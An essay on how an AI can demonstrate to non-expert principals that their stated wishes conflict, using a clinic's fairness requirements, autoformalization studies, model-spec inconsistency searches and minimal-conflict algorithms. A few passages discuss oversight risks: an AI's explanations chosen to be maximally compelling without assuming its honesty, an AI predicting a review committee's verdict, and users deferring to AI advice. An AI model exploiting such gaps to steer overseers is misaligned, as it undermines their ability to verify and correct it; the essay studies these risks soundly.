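# How an AI can show people that their own wishes conflict, so that they can check it themselves

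## When a person's own wishes conflict and they cannot see it

People tell AI systems what they want in ordinary language, for example in a list of requirements, a policy, or a set of principles. Some of these documents contain wishes that cannot all be satisfied together, and the people who wrote them often cannot tell. An AI that works for them may find the conflict first. It then has to explain the conflict to people who know less about the matter than it does, and they need a way to check whether it is right. This is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Writers in that field use the word "principal" for the person or group whose wishes an AI should serve.

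Take an imaginary clinic whose board wants a tool that screens patients for an illness. The clinic serves two groups. In group A half of the patients have the illness, in group B one in five. Every tool on the market makes some mistakes. After several meetings the board gives an AI assistant four wishes to turn into a purchase:

1. A patient whom the tool flags should be equally likely to be ill in both groups.
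2. The tool should miss the same share of the ill in both groups.
3. It should falsely flag the same share of the healthy in both groups.
4. Results should come within a day.

The AI answers that no tool can meet all four wishes. The board is understandably puzzled, because the first three look like different ways of asking for the same decent treatment. Under wish 1, a positive result means the same thing whoever gets it, and wishes 2 and 3 spread the tool's mistakes evenly. Nobody on the board is a statistician, so the members can believe the AI, ignore it, or ask it to show them why.

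### Four kinds of conflict

A person's wishes conflict, or are incoherent, when nothing can satisfy them all, given the stated facts and rules. The simplest case is a preference cycle. A board member prefers scanner X to scanner Y because it is more accurate, Y to Z because it is cheaper, and Z to X because it takes up less room. She made each comparison on a different afternoon, for a good reason. But no ranking fits all three, and whichever scanner she buys, she would prefer another.

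The board's wishes conflict because of the facts, not because the wording of its list is contradictory. If illness were equally common in both groups, or if the tool never erred, the three fairness wishes could all be met, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar conflicts in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. They count two rules of equal authority as inconsistent when both apply in some feasible situation and no behaviour could satisfy both, even after considering the surrounding exceptions and examples. Under one rule, the model should transform text without comment when a program will use the output, and under another it should point out false premises. Each rule seems right on its own, but they conflict when a developer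 asks for a bare translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed into an automated system.

People can also make a choice that breaks a rule they endorse. Another board member accepts that an option nobody wants should not affect the choice between the remaining two. He chooses a cheap scanner over a mid-priced one, but switches to the mid-priced one when a very expensive model that nobody wants is added to the list. His two choices together conflict with his rule. He could resolve the conflict by giving up the rule, and he might be right to do so.

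A group's majority decisions can contradict each other even when every member is consistent. Christian List shows this with three judges, and the same thing can happen on a three-member board that agrees to buy a tool if, and only if, it is both accurate and affordable. The first member thinks it is both. The second thinks it is accurate but too expensive, and the third thinks it is affordable but inaccurate. The board votes two to one that the tool is accurate, two to one that it is affordable, and two to one against buying it.

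More detail can settle a vague wish, but when wishes conflict, the person has to relax or drop at least one of them. If the board had asked for results "soon", for example, the AI could not tell whether a two-day tool would do, but it could find out by asking. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, separate preferences that are too incomplete to yield an answer from problems that have no solution even when every preference is known. They tested four language models and found them poor at telling either kind from ordinary solvable cases. When preferences were incomplete, the models mostly filled the gap with an assumption of their own. For instance, when asked which of two bundles of goods a person would prefer, they chose the one with the single best item, even if it held nothing else and the other bundle held twenty items.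 This confusion is easy to fall into, though newer models may do better than these four, which all date from 2025.

People can also change their minds without their wishes conflicting. If a board asked in March for results within a week, and in June for results within a day, the second request replaced the first. An AI that treated every request in old minutes as current would find many conflicts that don't exist.

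### Deferring and verifying

People defer when they accept a claim because of who makes it, and verify when they accept it because it passed checks that they carried out and that a false claim would probably fail. A board member who reads the AI's explanation and nods because it flows well has not verified it, since a false explanation could flow just as well. A demonstration here means an explanation whose steps the listener can check and that would fail those checks if the claim were false.

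Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. If an AI says only that a maze has a way out, a person must trust it, ignore it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, anyone can check whether the route runs through a wall. Fok and Weld add that one blocked route does not show that the maze has no way out. This matters a good deal for the clinic, because the board has heard a similar claim, that no tool will work. Even if the AI showed the board a hundred tools that fail, another might work.

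Fok and Weld's survey of earlier experiments lists 29 tasks. In five of them, the explanation allowed people to check the answer, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, the team did not do better than either alone. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so when the AI gave only a recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, although Fok and Weld both proposed the theory and decided which explanations counted as checkable.

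A later experiment supports this. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether AI-written sentences were true, choosing sentences that a fact-checking AI was unsure about. Some participants saw only the search results and quotations that the AI had gathered. They scored 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help, and did no worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Participants who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained more when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence alone no longer helped, and the harm from showing verdicts with confidence scores got worse.

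Deferring matters more because AIs can be wrong about conflicts. Xie and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, a model that Anthropic released in July 2026, search groups of related rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. When they simply asked it to find inconsistencies, it reported 221, of which two human reviewers confirmed three. In most of the others, it had overlooked an exception, a worked example or a response that would have satisfied both rules. The researchers then required a concrete situation for each report, an argument that no behaviour could satisfy both rules, and an argument that the surrounding text did not resolve the matter. This time it reported 13, and the reviewers confirmed five, but the other eight still failed review. OpenAI actively maintains the document, so it probably contains few real contradictions, and false alarms will outnumber them. A board's first draft may contain more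 real ones.

An AI can also misread a person's wishes. *ORPilot* (2026), which describes a tool for turning business problems into mathematical models, distinguishes models that have no solution because the AI wrote them wrongly from those that have none because the user's constraints contradict one another. A user who sees only the word "impossible" can't tell which has happened. When Hosseini and colleagues gave their models the option of reporting that no solution existed, the models caught more of the unsolvable problems but also declared solvable ones unsolvable.

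If an AI reports no conflict, that is also only weak evidence that there is none. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' reviews of engineering requirements with faults that experts had identified. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of those faults and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound items. Most of the faults were not conflicts, so the figures do not transfer directly to the clinic.

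People are bad at declining to answer when an AI offers them an answer. In experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline. The researchers had picked questions that their AI got wrong. In one study, people without the AI declined 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%. In another, among participants with no money at stake, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76. Paying other participants for right answers and fining them for wrong ones helped somewhat, but they still declined far less often than people without the AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Shaw and Nave, who saw a similar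 pattern when 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles. Faulty advice lowered accuracy, yet consulting the AI still raised confidence. Film trivia is very different from a clinic's purchasing decision, which a board will presumably think about for longer. But the board's members do not provide independent checks if they have all read the same memo from the AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that people's errors resemble the model's more closely when the model assists them.

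Even if the AI is right about the conflict, another risk is that the board will ask it to choose which wish should give way. Whether the wishes conflict is a question of fact and logic, but the choice between them is the board's to make. A board that has just learned that its own wishes conflict may feel poorly placed to make that choice.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this sort of handover, among other things, in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They found users who asked it for moral verdicts and for complete scripts in personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe risk, a distorted picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks more highly than average, so approval ratings are a poor safeguard against these risks.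 Sharma and colleagues do not regard deference as harmful in itself, which seems right, since people sensibly leave many decisions to others. They did not study people whom an AI had told of a contradiction in their wishes. It is plausible that such people would hand over the choice, but experiments are needed to find out how people react to their own inconsistencies.

### Flag the conflict or tolerate it

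When an AI believes that a person's wishes conflict, the obvious response is to say so and ask. *ORPilot* recommends that software inform the user and stop when the user's constraints contradict one another, because rewriting the model won't help. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly proposes that AI help people deliberate about conflicts among their own wishes, such as when someone works more to support a family and finds that the work undermines their commitment to the family. It warns that a system that combines every layer of preference into one objective will favour whichever layer is easiest to observe.

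Asking is less simple when an AI has learned from a long series of human ratings and the latest rating contradicts the earlier ones. The latest may be the one that reflects what the person wants, but the earlier ratings have already shaped the system, and their effect is hard to undo. An AI could instead act only in ways that every resolution of the conflict would permit, which is safe but in the clinic's case might mean buying nothing.

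Others think that inconsistency is something to live with. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) defends using fairness measures that cannot all hold exactly, arguing that they preserve the values of different groups and that the trade-off becomes manageable once people accept meeting the measures approximately. The clinic's board may not need exactly equal miss rates; perhaps a gap of a few points would do. But how much slack it needs, and on which wish, depends on the conflict, so a board that does not understand the conflict cannot choose the slack until someone explains it.

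Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, argued in a December 2024 post that people need to stay involved, partly because humans are by definition more accurate than any AI on some questions about human values. Jain and colleagues kept the argument in their 2025 paper. Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, objected that this assumption is convenient on easy problems but fails on hard ones. He pointed out that people give different answers in different contexts, sometimes disagree with their own answers when asked about them, and may even prefer the result of a process that is not human. This would be a paradox if people were always accurate about their values.

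Bridgers replied for the group that the word "accurate" had been misleading, and that people can be wrong about their values and about what follows from them. The group meant that something is a human value only if humans hold it, so the information has to come from humans, however hard it is to get. Bridgers sketched a procedure in which people answer and debate questions, an AI drafts principles from their answers, and the people criticise the draft. The AI may object when a criticism is logically inconsistent with what those people said earlier.

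Steiner accepted the point about the source but not the plan, because people are not that consistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions shift with what they happen to have read and how someone frames the argument. Steiner thought the aim should be a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. Steiner added that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, and an AI that could predict its verdict would not need the committee to meet. *New year, new research agenda post* describes a similar programme, which aims to model human preferences in a principled way, including people's preferences about how they are modelled. Bridgers asked how anyone would know, without asking people, that the AI had learned the right notion or that its predictions were accurate.

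That last question seems to be the strong one, but the definitional argument settles less in the clinic's case than it first appears to. The board is the authority on whether it wants equal miss rates, but it has no special authority on whether they are compatible with its other wishes. That is arithmetic, and the AI may well be better at it. On questions with right answers, people may have little to add. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which agrees that judgments of value need human grounding, found that humans were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the items it tested. Tolerance does not remove the need to explain either. If the board's members want to hear about conflicts in their wishes, as many people would, an AI that models how they want to be treated will tell them.

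The AI may not always be able to show the board that its wishes conflict. Paul Christiano raised this problem in Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*. He considers calling an action good to the extent that a person would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. This standard would be far easier to use than one based on long, idealised reflection. But it works only if people can tell good actions from bad ones using explanations that the AI has chosen to be as compelling as possible, without assuming that the AI is honest or trying to help. Christiano asks whether that is feasible even in principle, or whether there is an inherent gap between the conclusions a system can reach and those it can convincingly justify to someone else. If the clinic's conflict fell into such a gap, the AI could be right, but the board could only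 take its word or ignore it.

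## Turning wishes into statements the person can confirm

To show the board that its wishes conflict, the AI has to rewrite them as statements exact enough for a person or a program to test. Computer scientists call this formalisation. It has to come first because nobody can prove anything about "fair" or "fast" until someone has decided what would count as unfair or slow.

If the AI writes down a wish that the board does not have, it may go on to prove, without a faulty step, that nothing can satisfy the list. A program that checks proofs would accept the result, because it checks only the steps, not whether the list matches what the board meant. The proof would be correct, but it would not show that the board's own wishes conflict.

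### One phrase, several readings

Suppose an early draft of the board's list had asked for a tool that is "equally accurate for both groups". That phrase has at least three exact readings, which are the first three wishes on the final list. Many people would read it in a fourth way, that the same share of all results is correct in each group.

Suppose a tool flags 80% of ill patients and clears 80% of healthy ones in both groups, and it screens 100 patients from each. In group A, where 50 are ill, it flags 40 ill patients and 10 healthy ones. In group B, where 20 are ill, it flags 16 ill patients and 16 healthy ones.

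| Reading of "equally accurate" | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 80% | 50% |
| Share of ill patients the tool misses | 20% | 20% |
| Share of healthy patients it falsely flags | 20% | 20% |
| Share of all results that are right | 80% | 80% |

A positive result is fairly reliable in group A but right only about half the time in group B, so the tool fails one reading and passes the other three. If the board had meant only one of those three, it could buy this tool without any conflict. If the AI had turned one phrase into three separate demands without telling the board, the AI itself would have created the conflict.

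### From the board's words to a list of premises

Gathering the wishes is the easy step, and the board can check the resulting list without help. Only its members know whether the June request replaced the March one, and whether the list leaves out something they care about.

The AI then writes each wish as an exact statement, which takes decisions even for the plainest wish. "Results should come within a day" could mean a day from the blood test or a day from the sample's arrival at the laboratory. The word "should" may set a firm limit, or a target that the board would give up for something better. Formal languages express these distinctions poorly. Xie and colleagues kept OpenAI's rules in ordinary language for this reason, arguing that translation loses the differences between "may", "should" and "must", along with defaults and exceptions. This is a serious worry with the 405 rules they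 counted, but with four wishes the AI can ask which ones are firm.

The background facts that the argument relies on come next. They are easy to leave out because they seem too obvious to mention. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) translated safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic and kept a separate list of such facts, for example that a flow rate cannot be negative.

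In the clinic's case, the AI has to add a less obvious premise, that every available tool catches some ill patients and also falsely flags some healthy ones. The board can ask the manufacturers whether this is true. The board already knows that every tool on the market makes some mistakes, but that isn't enough to make its three fairness wishes conflict. A tool that finds half of the ill in each group and never flags a healthy person makes plenty of mistakes, yet it meets all three wishes: everyone it flags is ill, it misses half of the ill in both groups, and it falsely flags nobody in either.

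A formal language can also contain hidden assumptions. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate textbook mathematics into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. According to one textbook, a non-empty set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The textbook takes for granted that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Lean's main library assigns the "inverse" zero to matrices that have none, so the translation also covers a set containing only the zero matrix, for which the statement is false. One of two AI judges and one of three human reviewers gave this translation ten out of ten.

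The AI then translates its exact statements back into plain words, so that the board can compare them with what it wrote. This catches many omissions, but a paraphrase can hide a fault. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) used back-translation on descriptions of what software should do. One faulty translation crashed whenever a certain item was empty, but its paraphrase read just like the original, and the model that compared the two gave it a perfect score. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) recommends translating back with fixed rules instead of a language model, which would at least stop a model from hiding a fault as it paraphrases.

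Concrete cases often reveal more, and a person can judge them without reading a formula. Hall and Eiers had a language model translate each of their 64 requirements five times. For 12 of them, the translations differed in meaning, and a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, found the cases where they disagreed. One requirement, for instance, didn't make clear whether a permitted temperature range included its endpoints, 33°C and 40°C. Two others covered flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. Translations can also differ harmlessly, agreeing on every case. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) notes that one statement can have several formal versions that vary only in names or structure.

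For the clinic, the tool in the table is such a case. The AI can describe it in numbers of patients and ask whether the board would call it equally accurate. If a member says no because half of the flagged patients in group B are healthy, she has shown that she holds wish 1, even if she would have worded it differently.

Liu and colleagues' system keeps both the most likely translation under which the software works as described and the most likely one under which it doesn't, because assuming that the programmer got it right would hide bugs. If the two translations differ, the system asks the user about a case where they give different results. In the tests, a program with access to the right answer stood in for the user. An AI could do the same with wishes by showing the board the most natural reading under which they conflict next to the most natural one under which they don't.

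Finally, the person confirms or corrects each statement, and the result depends a lot on how the AI asks. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people sets of formal rules for a player in a simple game of capture the flag and asked whether the rules would keep the player safe and let it finish its task. Participants were right 45% of the time. They also tended to approve the rules, which made them worse at spotting bad ones. The software won't catch these mistakes because, as *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) warns, a tool will apply a rule even when its user has misunderstood it. So the board should not be asked to approve formulas, and it should judge a case before hearing what the AI's version implies.

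The board still cannot check on its own whether the formula behind a plain sentence matches that sentence. It needs a second translator, either a statistician or another AI, to write a formula from the board's own words without seeing the first one. If the two formulas differ in meaning, a solver can look for a case where they give different results, and the board can judge which result matches what it meant.

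Even if the two agree, both could be wrong. Hall and Eiers had a model translate all 64 requirements into words and back into logic, and none changed its meaning. But the same model did all the translating, so a consistent misreading would have gone undetected. The model also rewrote the 12 unclear requirements until its five translations agreed, which shows that it translates the new wording consistently, but not that the wording says what the engineers meant. A search for contradictions doesn't reveal mistranslations either. Hall and Eiers planted a fault in each requirement in turn, including one that reversed what the machine should do when its fluid is too cold, and every resulting set of requirements was still consistent.

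### How often the translation is right

Language models have quickly become much better at this. *Beyond Compilation* tested them on translating 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. It counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted its form and two AI judges both gave its meaning at least nine out of ten. On a random sample, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. Pairs of reviewers agreed with each other between 76% and 91% of the time.

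By this measure, a system built on GPT-5.2 with search tools and error messages from Lean produced well-formed statements 87.2% of the time but faithful ones only 57.7% of the time. The error messages improved form far more than meaning. Nearly half of the additional statements that Lean accepted because of them failed the test of meaning.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did much better without any tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of the statements from each. Two AI reviewers examined the 54 well-formed translations it rejected, and attributed only four of the rejections to the translator and most of the others to mistakes by the judge. The newer models' error rate is probably low for this kind of text, but the true rate is unknown because one of the reviewers was Opus 5.5 itself and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

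Textbook theorems are more exact than most people's wishes, though. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) used two models at two settings to produce four translations of each text. All four meant the same thing for 86.7% of instructions to robots, which averaged nine words, but for 25% of sections of Virginia's driving law, which averaged 273 words. The researchers then had the models revise their translations using the cases on which the translations differed. For each of 106 laws, raters judged one case that the final translation counted as a violation, and for 89 laws a majority agreed that it was one. This is encouraging, but one correct case per law is little evidence that the rest of the translation is right.

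A second AI that checks the first one's work can miss mistakes too. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 460 pairs of informal and formal statements. GPT-6 Astra, the best at finding faults, judged whether a translation was faithful with 93.1% accuracy, averaged over faithful and faulty translations. But it found every fault in only 34.3% of the faulty translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more faults. If a second translator reports one mistake to the board, someone should check the corrected version again.

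The same study also tested models on ambiguous statements by removing the surrounding text that settled the meaning. Astra identified only 28.2% of the resulting cases as undecidable. In most of the others it supplied an assumption of its own, much as the models in Hosseini and colleagues' tests did with incomplete preferences. Astra nearly always judged both readings correctly when the text spelled them out, so the problem was that it failed to detect the ambiguity. The clinic faces the same risk, because an AI may translate "equally accurate" correctly under one reading and never tell the board that there were others.

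Human experts overlook such choices too. Feng and colleagues describe a collection made by experts in which one theorem covered only the complex numbers, although the textbook meant the real numbers as well. Other experts later corrected the theorem.

### Contradictions in developers' own rules

The developers of language models are principals too. They write documents describing how a model should behave and use them in training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts in such documents by studying how models behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests in which two worthwhile values conflict and collected answers from twelve models. Three AI judges then compared the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's Model Spec.

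If the rules are clear and the five models' answers differ widely, at least one answer should comply. When all five fail, the rules may be at fault. The judges found that all five models broke the rules in 9.7% of the cases where the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least. Some of these failures came from conflicting rules. For example, the rule to assume good intentions conflicts with safety restrictions when a request has both harmful and legitimate uses.

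Other failures came from vague wording. The judges' agreement was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, they disagreed about a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. One judge found nothing false in it, while another thought the omission made it inaccurate. A developer could fix this by defining inaccuracy more clearly, without giving up either rule.

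This evidence is indirect, as Xie and colleagues point out. Models may disagree because of how their developers trained them, and outsiders do not know which version of the document shaped which model. If all models resolve a contradiction the same way, their behaviour will not reveal it. Xie and colleagues searched the text itself, and their reviewers confirmed five conflicts. One is between a rule to obey local law and a rule to tell users about anything omitted for legal reasons. These rules would conflict if a law forbade mentioning the omission.

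The results depended heavily on how the researchers divided the document. When the model received all of it at once, it reported 9 conflicts in one set-up and 16 in another, and the reviewers confirmed none of them. When it worked section by section, it found only the legal conflict, whose two rules are in the same section. It found the other four only when the researchers grouped the rules by topic. OpenAI's staff responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally.

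Raw counts of contradictions can mislead in other documents too. *Privacy Washing* (2026) cites a program, PolicyLint, that found contradictions in 14.2% of 11,430 privacy policies for Android apps. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), PolicyLint reported five contradictions in ten policies. All five were in one company's policy, and none was genuine. Language models reported about 31 on average, and no genuine contradiction appeared in the results of every combination of model and prompt.

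### Testing preferences that a system has inferred

Sometimes a system infers what people want from examples, so there are no written wishes to translate. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) describes a way for a person to test what the system inferred. For example, a self-driving car might learn from recordings in which drivers always stop for people walking dogs. The recordings don't show whether the drivers want to stop for all pedestrians, only for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object.

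The person asks the system to explain its preference in a familiar situation, such as a car meeting a dog with its owner, and the system shows how much weight it gives to each feature. If "dog" has little weight except in combination with "pedestrian", the person can see that the car might not stop for a stray dog, even though no recording contains one. She rejects the explanation, the system shows one based on another candidate preference, and she picks the one closer to the right reasons. The system then drops the preferences that don't fit her choice. The explanation is evidence of what the system has learned, because the weights are calculated from the learned preference and a different preference would usually produce different weights. The method improved predictions in unfamiliar situations, though only in five simple test problems.

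*Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) describes a dialogue with a similar purpose for programs that give advice on habits. Suppose a program recommends a run and the user objects that it is raining. The program may lack the information that it is raining or that the user minds the rain. If the disputed point follows from facts the program treats as certain, the program shows the smallest group of those facts that implies the point, and the user deletes whichever is wrong. Otherwise, the program asks what it should have assumed instead. Wolff and colleagues want users to scrutinise the program, and explicitly do not aim to win their trust. They had not yet tried the dialogue with users.

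### Whether the translation creates the wish

These methods all assume that people have an exact wish for the AI to capture, but perhaps they often don't. A board member who asked for equal accuracy may never have thought about flagged patients and missed patients separately, and may have had no view until the AI asked. If so, the translation partly creates the wish, and the AI then finds a conflict in something it helped to write.

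Saha and colleagues, who work on translation, concede that when a sentence has several plausible meanings, choosing one as correct adds information that the sentence did not contain. They discuss an instruction from a dataset that tells a robot to go first to one place, then to another, and stay there. The dataset's compilers thought the robot may pass through the second place on its way to the first. Saha and colleagues think it may not, because the word "first" would otherwise add nothing. Liu and colleagues also do not look for a single authoritative translation.

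The person's confirmation seems to settle what is meant, but only if it is genuine. In that case, it does not matter whether the board had the exact wish in March, as long as it understands the statement now and agrees to it. However, participants in the capture-the-flag experiment approved bad rules too readily, and Steiner's objection that people's conclusions shift with the framing applies here too. If the AI offers one reading and the board simply agrees, the AI has made the choice. The board's agreement means much more if it has seen a rival reading and judged a case on which the two differ. The board should also settle the readings before it learns which of them conflict, since members who know that one reading lets them keep all their wishes have a reason to prefer it.

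The board can still stand by a wish that it formed while answering questions, and that wish can rule out every tool on the market. The AI claims only that if the board wants these things, and these facts hold, no tool will meet all of its wishes. A member who answers "then that isn't what I meant" has corrected a premise, and the AI has to work out whether the wishes on the corrected list still conflict.

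## Finding the smallest set of wishes that conflict

The board has confirmed its four wishes, and the AI still finds that no tool can meet them all. If the AI tells the board only this, the board won't know which wishes to look at. Four wishes are few enough to think through, but an engineering specification may contain hundreds of requirements, of which perhaps three conflict. So the AI should narrow the list to the wishes that conflict before it explains why they do.

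A minimal conflicting set is a group of wishes that cannot all be met, though dropping any one of them makes it possible to meet the rest. Whether wishes conflict also depends on facts that nobody can drop. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates soft conditions, which a person might give up, from hard ones, which must hold. For the clinic, the four wishes are soft conditions. The hard conditions are that half of group A and a fifth of group B are ill, and that every available tool catches some ill patients and falsely flags some healthy ones.

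Let H be the hard conditions and M a set of wishes. M is a minimal conflicting set if nothing satisfies both H and every wish in M, but dropping any one wish from M makes it possible to satisfy H and the remaining wishes.

### Dropping wishes one at a time

The simplest way to find such a set is the deletion algorithm. It starts from a list of wishes that cannot all be met, takes out one wish, and uses a solver to test whether the rest can be met together. If they can't, the conflict doesn't depend on the removed wish, so that wish stays out. If they can, the wish goes back in. The algorithm repeats this until it has tried each wish once.

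Suppose the AI first removes wish 4, results within a day. The solver finds that the three fairness wishes still can't all be met, so wish 4 stays out. The AI then removes each fairness wish in turn, and each time the solver finds a possible tool that meets the other two. The table describes one such tool for each case, again with 100 patients from each group. The first is the one the AI used to ask what the board meant by "equally accurate".

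| Wish taken out | Patients flagged in group A | Patients flagged in group B | Wishes the tool meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a positive result means the same | 40 of 50 ill, 10 of 50 healthy | 16 of 20 ill, 16 of 80 healthy | It misses 20% of the ill and falsely flags 20% of the healthy in both groups |
| 2: equal share of the ill missed | 10 of 50 ill, 10 of 50 healthy | 16 of 20 ill, 16 of 80 healthy | Half of those flagged are ill, and it falsely flags 20% of the healthy, in both groups |
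| 3: equal share of the healthy falsely flagged | 40 of 50 ill, 10 of 50 healthy | 16 of 20 ill, 4 of 80 healthy | 80% of those flagged are ill, and it misses 20% of the ill, in both groups |

All three fairness wishes therefore go back in, and they form the minimal conflicting set. The test determines whether such a tool is possible given the facts, not whether anyone sells one. If the board wants to know about the tools on sale today, the AI has to add their properties to the hard conditions, and may then find other conflicts.

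One pass through the list is enough because adding wishes to a set that is already impossible can't make it possible. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) names this as the only assumption such methods need. If removing wish 1 makes the conflict disappear, removing it from a shorter list will too, so the algorithm doesn't have to try wish 1 again. A list of 100 wishes needs 100 tests.

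Other methods need fewer tests when the conflict is small and the list is long, but they are harder to follow. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, a 2020 paper on one of them, reports that people often complain they cannot see why it returns a minimal set. The board can still check that each wish in the set matters without understanding how the AI found the set. It can do this by looking at the three tools in the table, which takes only counting and division.

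A minimal set also saves the board from studying wishes that have nothing to do with the conflict. It need not discuss whether it could wait two days for results, since waiting would not help. *COINS* (Ouis, Jussien and Boizumault, 2002) gives an example from timetabling a two-day seminar. An older method listed all six constraints entered so far as the cause of the conflict. The paper's method showed that four of them already conflicted, so the organisers could keep the other two unchanged.

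People also seem to prefer shorter explanations. Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, showed 127 people pairs of explanations for why a scheduler had put two meetings at certain times. One explanation cited two people's preferences and the other cited three or four. When the longer one cited three, 64% found the shorter one easier to understand, and when it cited four, 81% did. Most also said they would rather give someone else the shorter one. However, the researchers did not test whether people were better at catching a mistake in a short explanation.

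The example tools can also help board members notice that a wish is missing from their list. The tool in the second row misses 80% of the ill people in group A, and no clinic would buy it. It counts as possible only because the board never said that the tool should find most ill people, and a member who sees it may well realise this.

### Repairs have to break every conflict

A minimal repair is a set of wishes whose removal lets all the others be met together, and restoring any one of the removed wishes would bring back a conflict. The board's four wishes contain one conflict, among wishes 1, 2 and 3, so there are three minimal repairs, each of which drops one of those wishes.

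Suppose the board adds a fifth wish, that the tool should find at least half of the ill in each group. Under wishes 1 and 3, the share of the ill that a tool finds in group A must be a quarter of the share it finds in group B. Even a tool that found all the ill in group B would find only 25% of them in group A. Wishes 1, 3 and 5 therefore form a second minimal conflict, and dropping wish 2 no longer solves the problem. The minimal repairs are now to drop wish 1, wish 3, or both wishes 2 and 5.

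A minimal repair doesn't always drop the fewest wishes. Dropping wishes 2 and 5 is minimal because restoring either one brings back a conflict, even though other repairs drop only one wish. The board might even prefer this repair if it cared a great deal about wishes 1 and 3, since the number of wishes dropped doesn't measure how much they matter to the person who holds them.

A repair has to remove at least one wish from every minimal conflict. If it left every wish in one of those conflicts on the list, the list would still be impossible. Removing a wish from every minimal conflict is also enough to make the list possible, because any impossible list contains a minimal conflict, which the deletion algorithm would find, and the remaining list contains none. Mathematicians call a set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection a hitting set, so the minimal repairs are exactly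 the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts.

The rule also works in reverse, so the conflicts can be found from the repairs, as *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2023) explains. In the example with five wishes, the repairs are {1}, {3} and {2, 5}. The smallest sets that share a member with each repair are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 5}, which are the two conflicts. According to *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (2012), researchers have discovered this relation several times, and the first was probably Reiter, who worked on diagnosing faulty systems. In his work, a conflict is a group of parts that cannot all be working, and a repair is a possible diagnosis.

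A board that receives both lists can therefore compare them with pencil and paper. If a proposed repair leaves one of the listed conflicts untouched, the AI has made a mistake. But the comparison cannot reveal a listed conflict that isn't real, because the AI would have calculated the repairs from the same false conflict.

The list of conflicts is easy to confuse with the list of repairs. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, when dinner and the match both fall in the evening. By the paper's own definition, the conflict is the pair of cooking and the match, and the repairs are two separate sets, one containing cooking and the other the match. But the paper prints those two sets as the conflicts, which would mean that the parent could neither cook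 nor go to the match, even with the whole evening free.

### Why the lists get long

Larger problems may have too many conflicts for anyone to read. Suppose a clinic wants ten pieces of equipment that all cost the same, and it can afford four. Any five of them form a minimal conflict, because the clinic can't buy all five but can buy any four of them. Five pieces can be chosen from ten in 252 ways, so there are 252 minimal conflicts. A minimal repair gives up six pieces, and there are 210 such repairs.

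Ten wishes can have at most 252 minimal conflicts. No minimal conflict can contain another, since the larger one would then not be minimal. Under that condition, the largest possible number of conflicts is the number of ways to pick half of the wishes, rounded down if the total is odd. For 19 wishes, the limit is 92,378. Ouis and colleagues use the same bound to work out how much memory their system might need. Real lists usually contain far fewer conflicts, but the number can still grow much faster than the number of wishes.

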